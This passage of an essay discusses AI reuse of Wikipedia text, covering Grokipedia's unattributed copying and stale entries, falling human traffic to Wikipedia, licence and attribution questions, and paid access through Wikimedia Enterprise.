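Exact matches are much stronger evidence of copying. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India opened with the same sentences as Wikipedia's, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996", without a licence notice. Those few facts may have little copyright protection, but copying a longer passage without one would very probably breach the licence. The operator could have avoided the problem by adding the footer it already used on more than half the site.

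A proper notice doesn't make a copy accurate or current. PolitiFact found Grokipedia entries that were nearly identical to Wikipedia's except for wrong or missing references. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) reports that the site stopped updating, and according to Adair, the halt lasted until late September. A chatbot that fetched an article from Wikipedia during those months would have given its users newer text than Grokipedia did.

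The Wikimedia Foundation's response to Grokipedia focused more on how Grokipedia used Wikipedia's text than on the copying. Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, told PolitiFact that Wikipedia's content is "open source by design" and that the Foundation expects people to use it in good faith. She objected to platforms that extract content selectively and filter it through "opaque and unaccountable algorithms".

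### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

More broadly, Wikimedia worries that people who get answers from AI will stop visiting Wikipedia. In Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI*, from early 2026, the Foundation warns that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers to improve articles and fewer donors to pay for the site.

Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026), in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, report that human traffic to all the Wikipedias was 8% lower in 2025 than in 2024. In the first five months of 2026 it fell by a further 11.7% on average. Human page views fell to 12.4 billion in May 2026, the lowest for any month in records going back to 2015.

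AI is probably a large part of the explanation, but not all of it. Search engines' share of Wikipedia's human traffic fell from 48% in 2022 to 36% in 2025, as they answered more questions on their own pages. The Foundation's Marshall Miller blames social media as well as generative AI. The effect on volunteers is less certain. In a paper commissioned by Wikimedia's Swiss branch, Tarkowski and Valdelli describe some of the possible effects on editing as hypothetical and note that nobody has precisely measured how much Wikipedia gained from search traffic.

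The licence doesn't require anyone to send visitors to Wikipedia. Tarkowski and Valdelli acknowledge that large-scale reuse by AI companies is exactly what open licences were meant to allow. They think the companies should give something back, and Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, similarly argue for a settlement between the groups involved. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) describes the organisation's licences as still important but not sufficient for the problems AI raises. These arguments for new agreements or rules don't make it a breach to copy an article with proper credit today.

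Refusing to reproduce articles would do little to bring visitors back to Wikipedia. If a chatbot tells someone the height of a lighthouse, they no longer need to open Wikipedia, even if the answer doesn't copy a single sentence. Such questions are surely far more common than requests for a full article, and a ban on verbatim reproduction wouldn't affect them. White similarly distinguishes wider access to knowledge, which she welcomes, from AI companies that drain the projects supplying it.

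Refusing and directing the user to the article might well bring Wikipedia more visits than supplying a full copy with a link. A company could reasonably refuse for that reason, but it should then give that reason instead of citing copyright.

Credit can help Wikipedia even when the chatbot supplies the text. Wikimedia's attribution framework suggests adding invitations to edit or donate, and a chatbot could print one below an article. Regulators may require credit where a licence doesn't. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to take steps to attribute its search content clearly and accurately. But Creative Commons warns that people can receive credit and still lose the traffic that paid for their work.

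Reuse also costs Wikimedia money. In a presentation on this problem, Wikimedia sums up its position as "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". Automated programs account for 35% of its traffic but 65% of the requests that are most expensive to serve, according to Tarkowski and Valdelli.

Companies that use a lot of Wikipedia's content can pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, a service that delivers the text more efficiently. Techdirt reports that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had joined Google as customers by early 2026. The licence already lets these companies copy the articles for free, so they are paying for reliable delivery.
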